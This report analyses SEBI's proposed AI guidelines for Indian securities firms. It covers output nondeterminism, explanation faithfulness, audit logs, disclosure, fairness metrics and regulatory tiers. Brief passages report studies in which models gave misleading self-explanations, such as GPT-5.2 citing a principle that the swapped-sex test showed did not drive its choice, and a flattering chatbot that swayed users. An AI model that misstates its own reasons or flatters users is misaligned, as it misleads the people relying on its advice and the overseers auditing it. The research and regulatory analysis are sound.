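The language model's output is harder to reproduce. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time.

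In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which researchers asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

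The variation arises because a server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may change too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, does not prevent this.

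Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded such a near-tie. In one run "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a mathematics test with only 30 problems, the least stable model's accuracy varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. On a larger test, it was about 1 point for the same model. Calculating with more digits removed nearly all the variation.

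Models also give inconsistent answers on financial tasks. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models 480 times in total on questions about company filings, client summaries and database queries. At a temperature of zero, two small models gave identical output every time, but the largest did so in only 12.5% of runs. They concluded that small models suit regulated work better. The evidence is thin, since they tested only one model of the largest size, with 16 runs per condition. The Thinking Machines Lab experiment also gives reason to doubt that size is the cause, because a model almost twice as large gave 1,000 identical answers after the researchers changed how the server did its calculations.

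The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes free software with a similar repeatable mode, which a firm can use if it runs its own model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) discusses a method that causes less slowdown by enforcing repeatability only for the requests that need it. The invented broker can't do any of this because it rents its model and the AI company controls the servers.

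If SEBI insisted on identical wording, it would therefore rule out many rented language models while doing little for clients. A client is no worse off if the same advice comes in different words, and a model could meet the requirement by giving the same unsuitable advice every time. A more sensible rule would require the recommended fund and the important facts to stay the same. Khatchadourian and Franco measured something close to this by checking separately whether the sources or numbers in an answer had changed.

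### Can a language model explain itself?

The language model's message gives reasons for choosing a fund, but those reasons may not have affected the choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models' explanations were faithful by changing the question and seeing how the model responded.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and collected an explanation with each answer. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. For most tasks, the similar question differed from the original in no more than two details.

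The researchers scored explanations by how much of the possible improvement they delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has recovered 9 of the 30 missing points and scores 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on 7,000 pairs of questions. Models' own explanations helped more than those that other models, including stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour that an outsider lacks.

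However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. In an income-prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when a person's education had changed, and 1.25 times as common when their occupation had. Brokers may well use clients' education and occupation in their own models.

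*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models could classify a text and then edit it just enough to change their own answer. A model that can identify what its answer depends on should be able to do this. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. When models were told to identify their key reasons before editing, their edits were smaller and closer to what human readers had marked as important, but changed the models' answers less often.

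That result is a concern for firms that plan to satisfy SEBI by having their model write out its reasons in a neat template. Buying a newer model may not solve the problem. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models gave more faithful explanations in one family of open models, but found no clear trend among the commercial models, which dated from late 2025. Both studies used questions with a fixed set of answers, so their figures may not apply to a long conversation about savings.

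The broker can run a similar test itself. If the message says that the model chose a bond fund because the client needs her money in two years, staff can change two years to ten and keep everything else the same. If the model still picks the bond fund, the stated reason probably did not determine the choice. Staff should run each version several times, since the answer might vary even when the input is unchanged.

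### What a firm can record and replay

Even if a firm cannot explain a model's output, it can keep records that trace how the output was produced. For each recommendation, a broker could store the client's data and score, the exact text sent to the language model, the model's version and settings, and its reply. The broker should also keep the message the client finally saw, in case other software edited the reply. If the model read a fund's fact sheet, the broker needs a copy of the sheet as it stood that day. With these records, the broker will often be able to find the cause of a bad recommendation, such as an out-of-date fact sheet or a missing time limit for the client.

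Records matter even more for AI agents, language models that can use other software to look things up or take actions. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined 2,957 agent runs on invented compliance and data-repair cases. On the data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%.

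Differences between an agent's runs can be harmless, as when it makes the same two checks in a different order, but they can also matter a great deal. In one case involving a negative trade price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. A firm that compared only the final decisions would have missed this difference.

The study also shows how easily logs can be wrong or incomplete. When the software could not find a decision in a model's reply, it filled in a default without marking it as one. For some cases it rewrote the logs and left the tools' results blank. The logs also listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the requests had not set one. A broker whose logs had similar faults could hold five years of records and still be unable to show what happened.

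SEBI would also need to specify how many replays count as a test. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. The chance that all k replays agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three replays and about 43% for eight. A firm could make its model look more repeatable by running fewer replays.

The broker should also decide whether to replay October's recommendation with October's fund data or with today's. Using October's data shows whether the model behaves the same way, which is better for investigating a complaint. Using today's data mixes changes in the model with changes in the market, but is better for checking whether the recommender still works.

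### Testing a model that the firm cannot inspect

The broker remains responsible for the rented model under Regulation 16C, but the AI company might not share the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its training data. Without them, the broker cannot document the model's development as SEBI proposes, or retrain the model on rare market events. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms that responded only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

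Stress tests are also less reliable when a model's training data is secret. Staff might ask the model to choose funds as though it were February 2020, but its training data may include accounts of the crash that followed. A cautious answer could then come from those accounts rather than from analysis of the information available at the time, and the broker has no reliable way to tell which. Invented scenarios are safer for stress tests.

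The broker can still test the model from outside. It could write 200 realistic client questions with clear conditions for passing, such as never recommending a fund outside the approved list. If the model passed all 200, a standard statistical rule would put its true failure rate probably below about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200), provided the questions resemble those of real clients. At 100,000 messages a month, up to 1,500 could still be bad.

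Running the same questions every week would help the broker notice if the AI company had changed the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compared outputs to detect whether a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Ordinary variation between runs makes such a change harder to spot, so update notices required by contract would be better evidence. The contract should also cover withdrawn models. If the company retires this version in two years, the broker will be storing inputs for another three years with no model to replay them on.

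SEBI's paper makes no exception for closed models. India's central bank, by contrast, allows lenders to use alternative checks, such as testing outputs against benchmarks (Kumari, *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, 3 December 2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs clearly better than simpler ones and the firm adds safeguards, including frequent repeatability tests and human oversight.

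The hypothetical broker would struggle to make that case for its language model, since simple rules can choose a fund from a short approved list. It could use those rules to choose the fund and the rented model only to write the message. It would still have to check the message for false statements, but it could explain, trace and repeat the choice of fund.

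## What would investors be told, and would it protect them?

Under the 2025 paper, firms would have to tell clients when AI may directly affect them, and explain what the tool does and how it can go wrong. Experiments suggest that a simple notice does little to change how people judge or use advice. Such a notice would be more useful to clients who want to compare firms or who later need to complain. SEBI also wants models to treat groups of clients fairly, but has not said how firms should measure fairness.

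### What a firm would have to disclose

In paragraph 5.2, SEBI lists algorithmic trading, portfolio management, and "advisory and support services" as examples of uses that require disclosure. Support services could include a chatbot that only helps customers reset their passwords. SEBI also lists high-frequency trading, in which programs place orders within fractions of a second, but a firm that trades only its own money this way has no clients to inform.

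The hypothetical broker would have to describe its recommender's purpose, risks, limitations, accuracy and cost. It would also have to describe the quality of the data behind the app's recommendations, including whether the data is accurate, complete and relevant. SEBI calls this list non-exhaustive, so a broker that covered every item could still leave out something SEBI considers necessary.

SEBI did not say when clients should get this information or what form it should take. A firm could put it in the terms a client accepts when opening an account, and not repeat it when the app recommends a fund two years later. SEBI did not propose requiring a new notice when the firm replaces its model. Nor did it propose giving clients a right to refuse AI and deal with a person, though it asked firms in general terms to provide for "users' autonomy and agency".

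A short notice beside each recommendation would probably help more. The broker's might read: "A computer model picked this fund from our list of 40. It did not use any information about your loans. You can call us to speak to an adviser before you invest." This gives the client information she can check and a way to act on it.

Data quality is harder to describe, especially for a rented language model whose training data is secret. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) tested language models with more than 197,000 questions about companies' finances and found that they were more accurate about companies with a high market value and plenty of attention from investors. One general statement about data quality would therefore not be enough. An honest notice would warn that the tool is less reliable on small companies, where investors also have fewer other sources to check it against.

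Language models might help firms write plainly. *Money Talks* (2025), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority on two pilots of consumer guidance, found that the models seemed to simplify financial concepts accurately, but that checking their output thoroughly required both human experts and automated tests.

### What advisers and analysts must already disclose

Some firms already have a narrower duty. In August 2024 SEBI proposed that investment advisers and research analysts (people or firms that publish recommendations on securities) disclose how much they use AI. According to Outlook Business' *Investment Advisers, Research Analysts Should Disclose AI Tool Usage to Clients*, this was partly to help clients make informed choices about these services. SEBI was also concerned that AI tools might accidentally expose data.

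An amendment dated 16 December 2024 legally required investment advisers to disclose their use of AI tools to clients, according to Taxmann's *SEBI Mandates Investment Advisers to Disclose Use of ‘AI Tools’ to Clients* (2024). SEBI placed the same duty on analysts and issued guidelines for both groups on 8 January 2025, as Fox Mandal's *RAs And IAs To Take On Additional Responsibilities* (2025) explains. Both groups had until 30 April 2025 to comply, according to Finsec Law Advisors.

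SEBI's master circular for research analysts, which collects its instructions to them, requires analysts to disclose the extent of their AI use when they give a client their terms and conditions, and to add to the disclosure "whenever required" (SEBI, 2026). It does not define "extent", so an analyst whose software drafts every report and one who uses a chatbot only to correct spelling could both write "we use AI tools in our research".

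The 2025 paper proposes extending disclosure requirements to brokers, portfolio managers and other firms with client-facing AI. Advisers and analysts would also have to disclose risks, limitations, accuracy and data quality, which the current rule doesn't require.

Firms may not comply fully. In *The Regulator's Perspective*, a March 2026 speech to investment advisers, Pandey (2026) said that SEBI's supervision still found "avoidable gaps in client disclosures". He was talking about disclosures in general, so the remark is not evidence that advisers hide their use of AI. He also put the number of registered advisers at about 1,000, which is few enough that SEBI could feasibly read all their AI disclosures and publish examples of good and bad ones.

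### Why an accuracy figure can mislead

Accuracy is the item on SEBI's list most likely to mislead an investor. Suppose a trading model is right on 60% of its calls, gains 1% when it is right and loses 2% when it is wrong. Its expected result per trade, before charges, is:

(0.60 × 1%) − (0.40 × 2%) = −0.2%

If a client put all her money into each of 100 such trades and the model was right on exactly 60, ₹1 lakh would shrink to about ₹81,000. The model would have to be right two-thirds of the time to break even on average. A model that is right only 40% of the time, but gains 3% when right and loses 1% when wrong, has an expected gain of 0.6% a trade. An investor who compared only the models' accuracy would choose the one with an expected loss.

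A firm can also get a high figure without skill, for example by recommending every share in a year when 70% of them rise. A useful disclosure would therefore include the average gain and average loss, the period covered, and a comparison with a simple alternative such as an index fund.

Publishing an accuracy figure may conflict with an existing rule for research analysts. SEBI says their advertisements must not imply "percentage accuracy" in a way that makes recommendations look free of risk. It defines an advertisement as any communication from the analyst that may influence an investment decision, which could easily include an accuracy figure disclosed under paragraph 5.2. An analyst might argue that a cautious figure with a warning does not make recommendations look risk-free, but it would be better for SEBI to state in the final guidelines whether the figure is allowed.

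SEBI already has a better way to check claims about performance. Its April circular, *Recognition and operationalization of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (PaRRVA)* (2025), created the framework for an agency that verifies them. CARE Ratings, a credit rating company, runs the agency, and the National Stock Exchange acts as its data centre. SEBI (2026) announced that the agency would begin regular service on 4 May 2026, covering investment advice, research and algorithmic trading.

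According to the National Institute of Securities Markets' *Regulatory Alert* (2026), advisers and analysts who wanted to publicize certified past performance had to enrol by 3 August 2026, and may use figures from before the agency existed only until 3 May 2028. Verified returns would expose the model in the example, because they reflect the size of its losses as well as their number. But they describe past performance, and a firm may since have replaced the model that produced it.

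Clients may also misread a figure that is correct and standardized. The FCA's *Navigating the disclosure trade-off* reports an experiment on the cost of loans in which participants had a poor understanding of the annual percentage rate, the standard measure for comparing loans. There is little reason to expect clients to better understand a model's accuracy, which has no standard definition.

### Does telling people about AI change what they do?

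Many of the experiments on this question report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. In 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, apparently because its use seemed less legitimate (summarized in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 2026). This happened whether or not participants already suspected it. Research on news found similar negative effects, while a study of advertising found both positive and negative ones, according to a review in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). All the participants in these studies were American, Dutch or British,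 so Indian investors might react differently.

An experiment on financial advice found a weaker effect. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 US adults short scenarios about money, each with advice. They wrote the advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum, but kept the facts and recommendation the same. Some participants saw a correct source label, some a false one and some none.

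Correct labels raised only one of the ten ratings, how well the advice fitted the person's situation (d = 0.40), and left the others unchanged. Participants rated AI-style advice higher for fit and overall quality when it was falsely labelled as coming from another source than when it had no label (d = 0.42 for both). They rated advice in the planner's style above AI-style advice on nine of the ten measures (d = 0.20 to 0.47).

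*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) is a further analysis by the same researchers, apparently of the same 285 people. It found that style, labels and the type of decision together explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in how participants rated the advice's quality, whether they trusted it and whether they would follow it. Participants judged invented cases with no money at stake, so these ratings may not predict what investors would do.

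In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), participants decided how much money to give an adviser to invest. They gave an average of €51,673 to an AI adviser with no quality assurance, €54,454 to a certified one and €56,020 to one whose software had passed a formal proof. The differences between these three groups, which had about 390 people in total, were not statistically significant. A human adviser got €59,696, significantly more than the AI advisers combined (d = 0.27). A larger experiment might find a small effect of certificates, but a firm should not count on its testing record to win clients' trust.

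*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings in a study of 2,610 people, who discussed real personal dilemmas, rather than money, with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust slightly (d = 0.11 to 0.18) but did not reduce the chatbot's influence on participants.

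Disclosure may matter more when it comes as a surprise, which could explain these mixed results. Someone using an app probably expects software to be involved, but a client who pays a human adviser may feel cheated on learning that a model wrote her plan. If so, the advisers whose clients would most want an honest notice also have the most to lose by giving one. The current rule makes it easy for them to say little because the word "extent" is vague.

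Because AI-style advice benefited from false labels, SEBI could add a rule that bars firms from presenting a model's advice under a human adviser's name or photograph unless that person has reviewed it. This rule would be easier to enforce than a duty to be transparent, because SEBI could compare the app's screens with the firm's records.

### How good is the advice?

An accurate notice does not correct bad advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) combined a survey with simulations to study what language models recommend. About half of the respondents said they used such models for financial advice. It found that the recommendations broadly agreed with life-cycle theory, economists' account of how people should save and invest as they age, but varied with users' gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. The recommendations also depended partly on what users asked, and someone who does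 not know that fees matter may never ask about them.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study, found a similar weakness. Personalized advice from language models improved investors' decisions only if the model had accurate information about their preferences. Participants also trusted a model with an extroverted personality more than one with a conscientious personality, although the extroverted model gave worse advice. A firm that chose its chatbot's personality by asking customers which version they liked could therefore end up with the worse adviser.

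People act on such recommendations. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed members of South Korean pension plans to divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 products. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated recommendation and could change their allocation, which 81% did. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the recommendations. For example, if one recommendation put 40 percentage points more into shares than the other, the portfolios would differ by about 15 points.

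The two groups took on different amounts of risk, but their portfolios' Sharpe ratios, which measure expected return relative to risk, did not detectably differ. Neither recommendation was clearly better for everyone, but the aggressive one could badly hurt a person close to retirement. It therefore matters more whether the firm matched the advice to the client than whether it mentioned AI.

### What disclosure can and cannot do for a client

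The best argument for disclosure is that it helps clients after something has gone wrong. A client who knows that a model chose her fund can ask the firm for its records of that recommendation. If the firm promised in its notice that the model accounts for when she needs the money, and the model did not account for her two-year limit, she has written evidence that the tool did not work as described. SEBI can use the same promise when it inspects the firm.

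Disclosure can also help people choose between firms, but SEBI would need to add a common format, because two brokers might describe similar recommenders so differently that nobody could compare them. Comparison would be much easier with a one-page form listing the charges, the products the model can recommend, what it does not take into account and how to reach a person.

The argument against relying on disclosure is that it leaves clients to find problems the firm is better placed to fix. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an online experiment that tested how well people could find such problems in loan decisions. Participants saw different kinds of explanation for an algorithm's decision and tried to judge whether the decision contained an error. Listing the data the algorithm had used made it harder for them to spot incorrect data but helped them challenge faulty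 reasoning, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian industry body AFIA.

Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that participants welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. A firm that surveys clients on whether a notice was helpful could therefore be falsely reassured. The FCA recommends testing people's decisions rather than relying on what they say about themselves. The broker could show 200 clients its notice with a recommendation that ignores an obvious need, and count how many spot the problem.

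Regulation 16C makes no exception for a firm that warned its clients, so even a clear notice would not excuse an unsuitable recommendation.

### What would count as a fair model?

The fairness principle, in paragraph 5.4, would bar models from favouring one group of clients over another. SEBI wants firms to use broad enough data and suggests teaching data scientists to recognize bias, but does not say which groups it means, how to measure unfairness or how much of it is acceptable. A law firm writing on Mondaq also notes the lack of thresholds, and sees the principle as a starting point for firms to develop their own systems.

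SEBI's guidelines on conflicts of interest, first issued in 2013, already tell intermediaries to treat clients fairly and "not discriminate amongst them", an instruction SEBI repeats in its circular for analysts. Read literally, though, a ban on favouring any group would conflict with the duty to give suitable advice. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old often need different products, so a good adviser treats them differently because of their age.

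A simple measure of fairness can make advice worse. Suppose a broker has 100 clients in each of two groups, and a risky product suits 50 clients in group A and 20 in group B. A perfect model would offer it to exactly those clients, at rates of 50% and 20%. If SEBI required equal offer rates and the broker set both at 35%, the broker would have to turn away some suited clients in A and offer the product to some unsuited clients in B.

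| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients suited to the product | 50 | 20 |
| Offers from a perfect model | 50 | 20 |
| Offers at an equal rate of 35% | 35 | 35 |
| Suited clients wrongly denied | 15 | 0 |
| Unsuited clients wrongly approved | 0 | 15 |

The broker would still make 70 offers but would now treat 30 clients wrongly. The 15 in group A might miss a good investment. The 15 in group B could lose savings they need, even though the equal rate was meant to help their group.

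The broker could instead check that the model offers the product to the same share of suited clients in each group, and to the same share of unsuited clients. A perfect model would pass because it would offer the product to every suited client and to no unsuited ones.

Because real models make mistakes, this measure can conflict with another reasonable one. Suppose that in both groups, the model offers the product to 80% of the clients it suits and 10% of those it doesn't. In group A, it makes 40 good offers and 5 bad ones, so 11% of the offers are bad. In group B, it makes 16 good offers and 8 bad ones, so 33% are bad. The model's error rates are the same in both groups, but an offer is three times as likely to be wrong for someone in group B.

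The broker could make the model stricter with group B, but the model would then probably miss more of the 20 suited clients in that group. This conflict arises whenever the groups have different shares of suited clients and the model sometimes makes offers to unsuited ones. More training for data scientists would not remove it. Somebody has to decide which mistake matters more, and for a risky product there is a good case that avoiding bad offers should come first.

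All these measures also depend on the broker knowing who is suited. If many people in group B earn cash that the sign-up form fails to record, the data might show only 20 suited people in the group when there are 40. A model that matched the data perfectly would still wrongly deny 20 people. Deleting the column that identifies the group would not fix this, because the missing income would still lower those people's scores.

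A usable rule would first have to name the groups. Possible choices include sex, age, language and region, which a firm may already have on record. Religion and caste are harder, because a firm might have to collect sensitive information to check whether its model discriminates. SEBI would then have to choose what to compare, such as offers, errors or clients' eventual losses, and how large a gap a firm must investigate. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's is a warning sign. The perfect model would fail that test, since its rate for B is two-fifths of its rate for A.

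Any threshold is hard to apply when there are few clients. If one group has 50 suited clients and the other has 20, a model that reaches 80% of each group on average could easily show a gap of 10 percentage points by chance. A large broker could collect enough data to tell whether the gap was due to chance, but a small adviser might never have enough clients.

Testing the model on invented clients would help with both privacy and small samples. A firm could write 500 pairs of profiles that are identical except for the client's sex or language, and count how often the recommendations differ within a pair. This would catch a model that reacts directly to those details, but would miss differences that arise because real clients ask different questions. To reduce those differences, a firm could ask every client the same questions about income, debts and when they need the money before the model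 recommends anything.

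## How strict would the rules be, and for whom?

Under the 2025 paper, a firm's duties would depend on what it uses AI for. Every duty would apply to a tool that may directly affect clients, but far fewer would apply to one used for internal compliance, surveillance or cybersecurity. SEBI worded most of the duties as things firms "should" do, so it is unclear whether SEBI could punish a firm just for ignoring them.

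### What the lighter tier leaves out

Under paragraph 6 of SEBI's paper, the rules in the lighter tier would be clauses (a), (f), (i) and "(n)" of paragraph 5.1, on governance, and all of paragraphs 5.3 and 5.5.

| Paragraph | Duty | In the lighter tier? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1(a) | Skilled team, documentation, ability to replay decisions | Yes |
| 5.1(b) | Risk controls, challenging the model's results | No |
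| 5.1(c) | Error handling and fallback plans | No |
| 5.1(d) | Designated senior manager | No |
| 5.1(e) | Vendor oversight and contract | No |
| 5.1(f) | Periodic reviews, accuracy results sent to SEBI | Yes |
| 5.1(g) | Rules on data ownership, access and encryption | No |
| 5.1(h) | Independent audit, findings sent to SEBI | No |
| 5.1(i) | Users' autonomy, sensitivity to cultural backgrounds | Yes |
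| 5.1(j) | Responsible and ethical outcomes | No |
| 5.1(k) | Logs detailed enough to reconstruct events | No |
| 5.1(l) | Switch between manual and auto feedback | No |
| 5.1(m) | Compliance with existing law | Not as written |
| 5.2 | Disclosure to clients, handling of complaints | No |
| 5.3 | Testing, monitoring, five years of records | Yes |
| 5.4 | Fairness and data quality | No |
| 5.5 | Privacy, cybersecurity, incident reports | Yes |

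The "regulatory lite" tier would drop ten of the thirteen governance clauses but keep all the testing, including shadow tests on live data, so it would save firms less work than its name suggests.

Paragraph 5.1 ends at (m), so SEBI's reference to "(n)" is to a clause that doesn't exist. SEBI may have meant (m), the duty to obey existing law, since it is the last clause and no firm could be exempt from it. If so, the error has little effect, because Regulation 16C makes firms in both tiers responsible for complying with the law.

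But the other letters could be wrong too. SEBI may have deleted an early clause from a draft and forgotten to update paragraph 6. Every later clause would then have moved up one letter, so the old (f) would now be (e), on vendors, and the old (i) would now be (h), on independent audits. That list would make more sense for a cybersecurity tool, because independent audits matter more there than sensitivity to cultural backgrounds. This is a guess from the lettering alone, but SEBI should check all the letters before it corrects one.

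Some legal commentaries have described the tiers wrongly. Sarthak Advocates & Solicitors' *Navigating Responsible Innovation* (2025) includes senior oversight in the lighter tier, although SEBI left that clause out. In *From Algorithms to Accountability* (2025), the law student Vibhor Maloo criticized SEBI for having no tiers. He also welcomed a requirement that each firm's board approve a framework for AI, which SEBI's paper does not contain.

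### Tools that could fall in either tier

SEBI sorts uses of AI into tiers by whether they "may directly impact" customers, and gives examples for each tier. A use can belong in one tier under that test and in another judging by the examples.

Suppose a broker has 1 lakh (100,000) clients, of whom 100 are manipulating share prices. Its surveillance model catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest clients, which is 999 people. If the system freezes every flagged account, about 92% of the frozen accounts belong to honest clients, who may be unable to sell their shares when prices drop sharply.

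SEBI lists surveillance as an example for the lighter tier, but a freeze directly affects the client. If SEBI's example decides the tier, the broker would not need an independent audit, a fairness check or a fallback plan for this model. If the effect on clients decides it, the broker would need all three and would also have to tell clients about the model's limitations. The broker could fairly object that disclosing those limitations would help manipulators avoid detection. That is a good reason to limit disclosure about surveillance tools, but it does not justify dropping the audit.

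The broker might also argue that the effect is indirect if an employee reads each alert and decides whether to freeze the account. This is reasonable if the employee investigates each alert, but if she approves every one within seconds, the model's output in effect determines whether the account is frozen.

Identity checks raise a different problem because an applicant is not yet a customer. If a model rejects an application to open an account because the applicant's name is spelled differently on her tax card and bank statement, then on a literal reading the broker has not affected a customer. The law firm Sarthak Advocates & Solicitors treats onboarding as client-facing. Another law firm, Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, counts identity checks among the legal obligations that firms use AI to meet, which makes them sound more like internal compliance.

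The full tier fits better. A model that often rejects names transliterated from certain languages could shut many people out of the market, and the lighter tier has no fairness duty requiring the broker to check for this. The final guidelines could settle this by adding "applicants" to the test.

SEBI names risk management as one of the main uses of AI but did not give an example for it. When a client has borrowed money to buy shares, a model that decides when to sell them can cost her a lot of money, even if the firm considers the model an internal tool.

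India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, instead sorts AI systems by their possible consequences. Its audit guidelines of 4 November 2026 set four risk tiers, from low to critical. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*, a system's tier depends on factors such as how much it decides by itself, how sensitive its data is, how many people it affects and how easily someone can undo the harm. By these criteria, the model that freezes accounts would probably rank above low, and even a moderate-risk system needs an annual independent audit. SEBI could use these criteria without adopting four tiers.

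### What Pandey has said about tiers

In August 2026 Pandey said the final guidelines "will provide for a tiered approach", according to Outlook Money's *Sebi to Issue AI/ML Guidelines for Capital Markets*. The report does not say how many tiers there will be or where SEBI will set the boundaries between them. Three days later, the lawyer Nakul Dewan wrote in a column, *AI Roulette*, that he expected the requirements to match the risk of each use. That would fit Pandey's remark in February, reported by Lokmat Times, that regulation was shifting its focus from entities to their activities and risks.

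Pandey also said in August that the framework "shall require" a kill switch, human involvement and data controls, apparently without limiting these requirements to client-facing tools. If they apply to every tool, the lighter tier will be stricter than the version SEBI consulted on, which omits the data governance clause and makes the other two controls optional. His November remarks, as reported in Mint's *Sebi to issue AI guidelines for capital markets soon* (2026), do not clarify whether the requirements apply to every tool.

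### "Should", "shall" and "possible"

In a legal text, "shall" normally creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation. SEBI used both words in the 2025 paper without explaining the difference.

Firms "shall" have independent audits, send the findings and their accuracy results to SEBI, and report glitches and breaches. They "should" designate a senior manager, plan for failures, keep detailed logs, tell clients about their use of AI, and treat clients fairly. The testing principle does not contain the word "shall", so even its five-year minimum for keeping records is only a "should".

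Some of these choices look accidental. Under 5.1(e), a firm "shall" understand its reliance on a vendor but only "should" have a clear contract with it. SEBI could quickly check the contract, but would struggle to prove that a firm didn't understand its reliance.

The controls in Annexure B are weaker still, since SEBI calls them merely "possible". Firms could not carry out some of them. A broker, for example, cannot designate a dominant AI company as a critical vendor for the whole market or make stock exchanges watch for herding. Parts of the annex are therefore better read as ideas for SEBI's own future rules than as advice to firms.

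Express Computer's *SEBI Prepares for Next Lap of Regulatory Measures for AI* concluded that SEBI had "chosen the guidance path" after its binding amendments of February 2025. That described SEBI's paper fairly, but Pandey's use of "shall require" a year later suggests that parts of the final text will be firmer.

### How SEBI could enforce a circular

A circular is a lighter instrument than a regulation, but it can still bind firms. If a circular says firms "shall" do something, SEBI could discipline an intermediary that does not, or fine it under the residuary clause of the 1992 act. Dewan also lists advisories among the documents SEBI can issue, but an advisory would be a weaker basis for a penalty.

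Stock exchanges do much of the everyday enforcement. Rana (2025), in *SEBI's Artificial Intelligence (AI) And Machine Learning (ML) Reporting Framework*, describes how this worked for SEBI's 2019 circular on reporting AI systems. The Metropolitan Stock Exchange, one of India's smaller exchanges, issued two circulars to tell its member brokers what to file and when. Brokers that used no AI had to file a declaration to that effect. By April 2019, brokers had to submit all filings through an online portal, after checking and approving them internally.

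The compulsory "nil" declaration for brokers that use no AI makes enforcement much easier. A broker that files nothing is in breach, and the exchange can prove it without examining any software. If the declaration were optional, the exchange could not tell whether that broker had no AI or had ignored the rule.

SEBI could enforce the AI guidelines by requiring firms to file an annual form listing each model's tier, the manager responsible for it and the date of its last audit. This would let SEBI identify firms that had done nothing, but not judge whether the audits were any good.

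A "should" can also matter indirectly. If a model that had not been tested as the guidelines recommend caused clients to lose money, SEBI could bring a case under a binding rule, such as the duty to give suitable advice, and cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. The firm could reply that it had tested the model well in another way. That defence would be harder to make if the guideline said "shall".

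Auditors can also give guidance force. According to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*, CERT-In's guidelines legally bind only the auditors it has approved, but those auditors will use them to judge companies' systems. People in the industry told Mint that companies might not comply, because non-binding guidelines usually have little effect. This problem would be especially likely in the lighter tier of SEBI's proposals, where no independent auditor would check compliance.

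### Principles or exact limits?

The five-year minimum is the only number in SEBI's five principles. Elsewhere the paper uses words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "periodic", which each firm would have to interpret for itself.

One argument for this approach is that firms as different as a stock exchange and a two-person advisory firm cannot sensibly have the same team or run the same tests. Another is that technology changes quickly. Pandey said in February 2026 that it was reshaping markets faster than any rule book, according to Rediff's *Sebi Chief on AI Risks & Regulation Evolution* (2026). If SEBI had written detailed tests in 2021, when IOSCO finished the report behind most of these principles, those tests would probably have suited trading algorithms but not covered chatbots.

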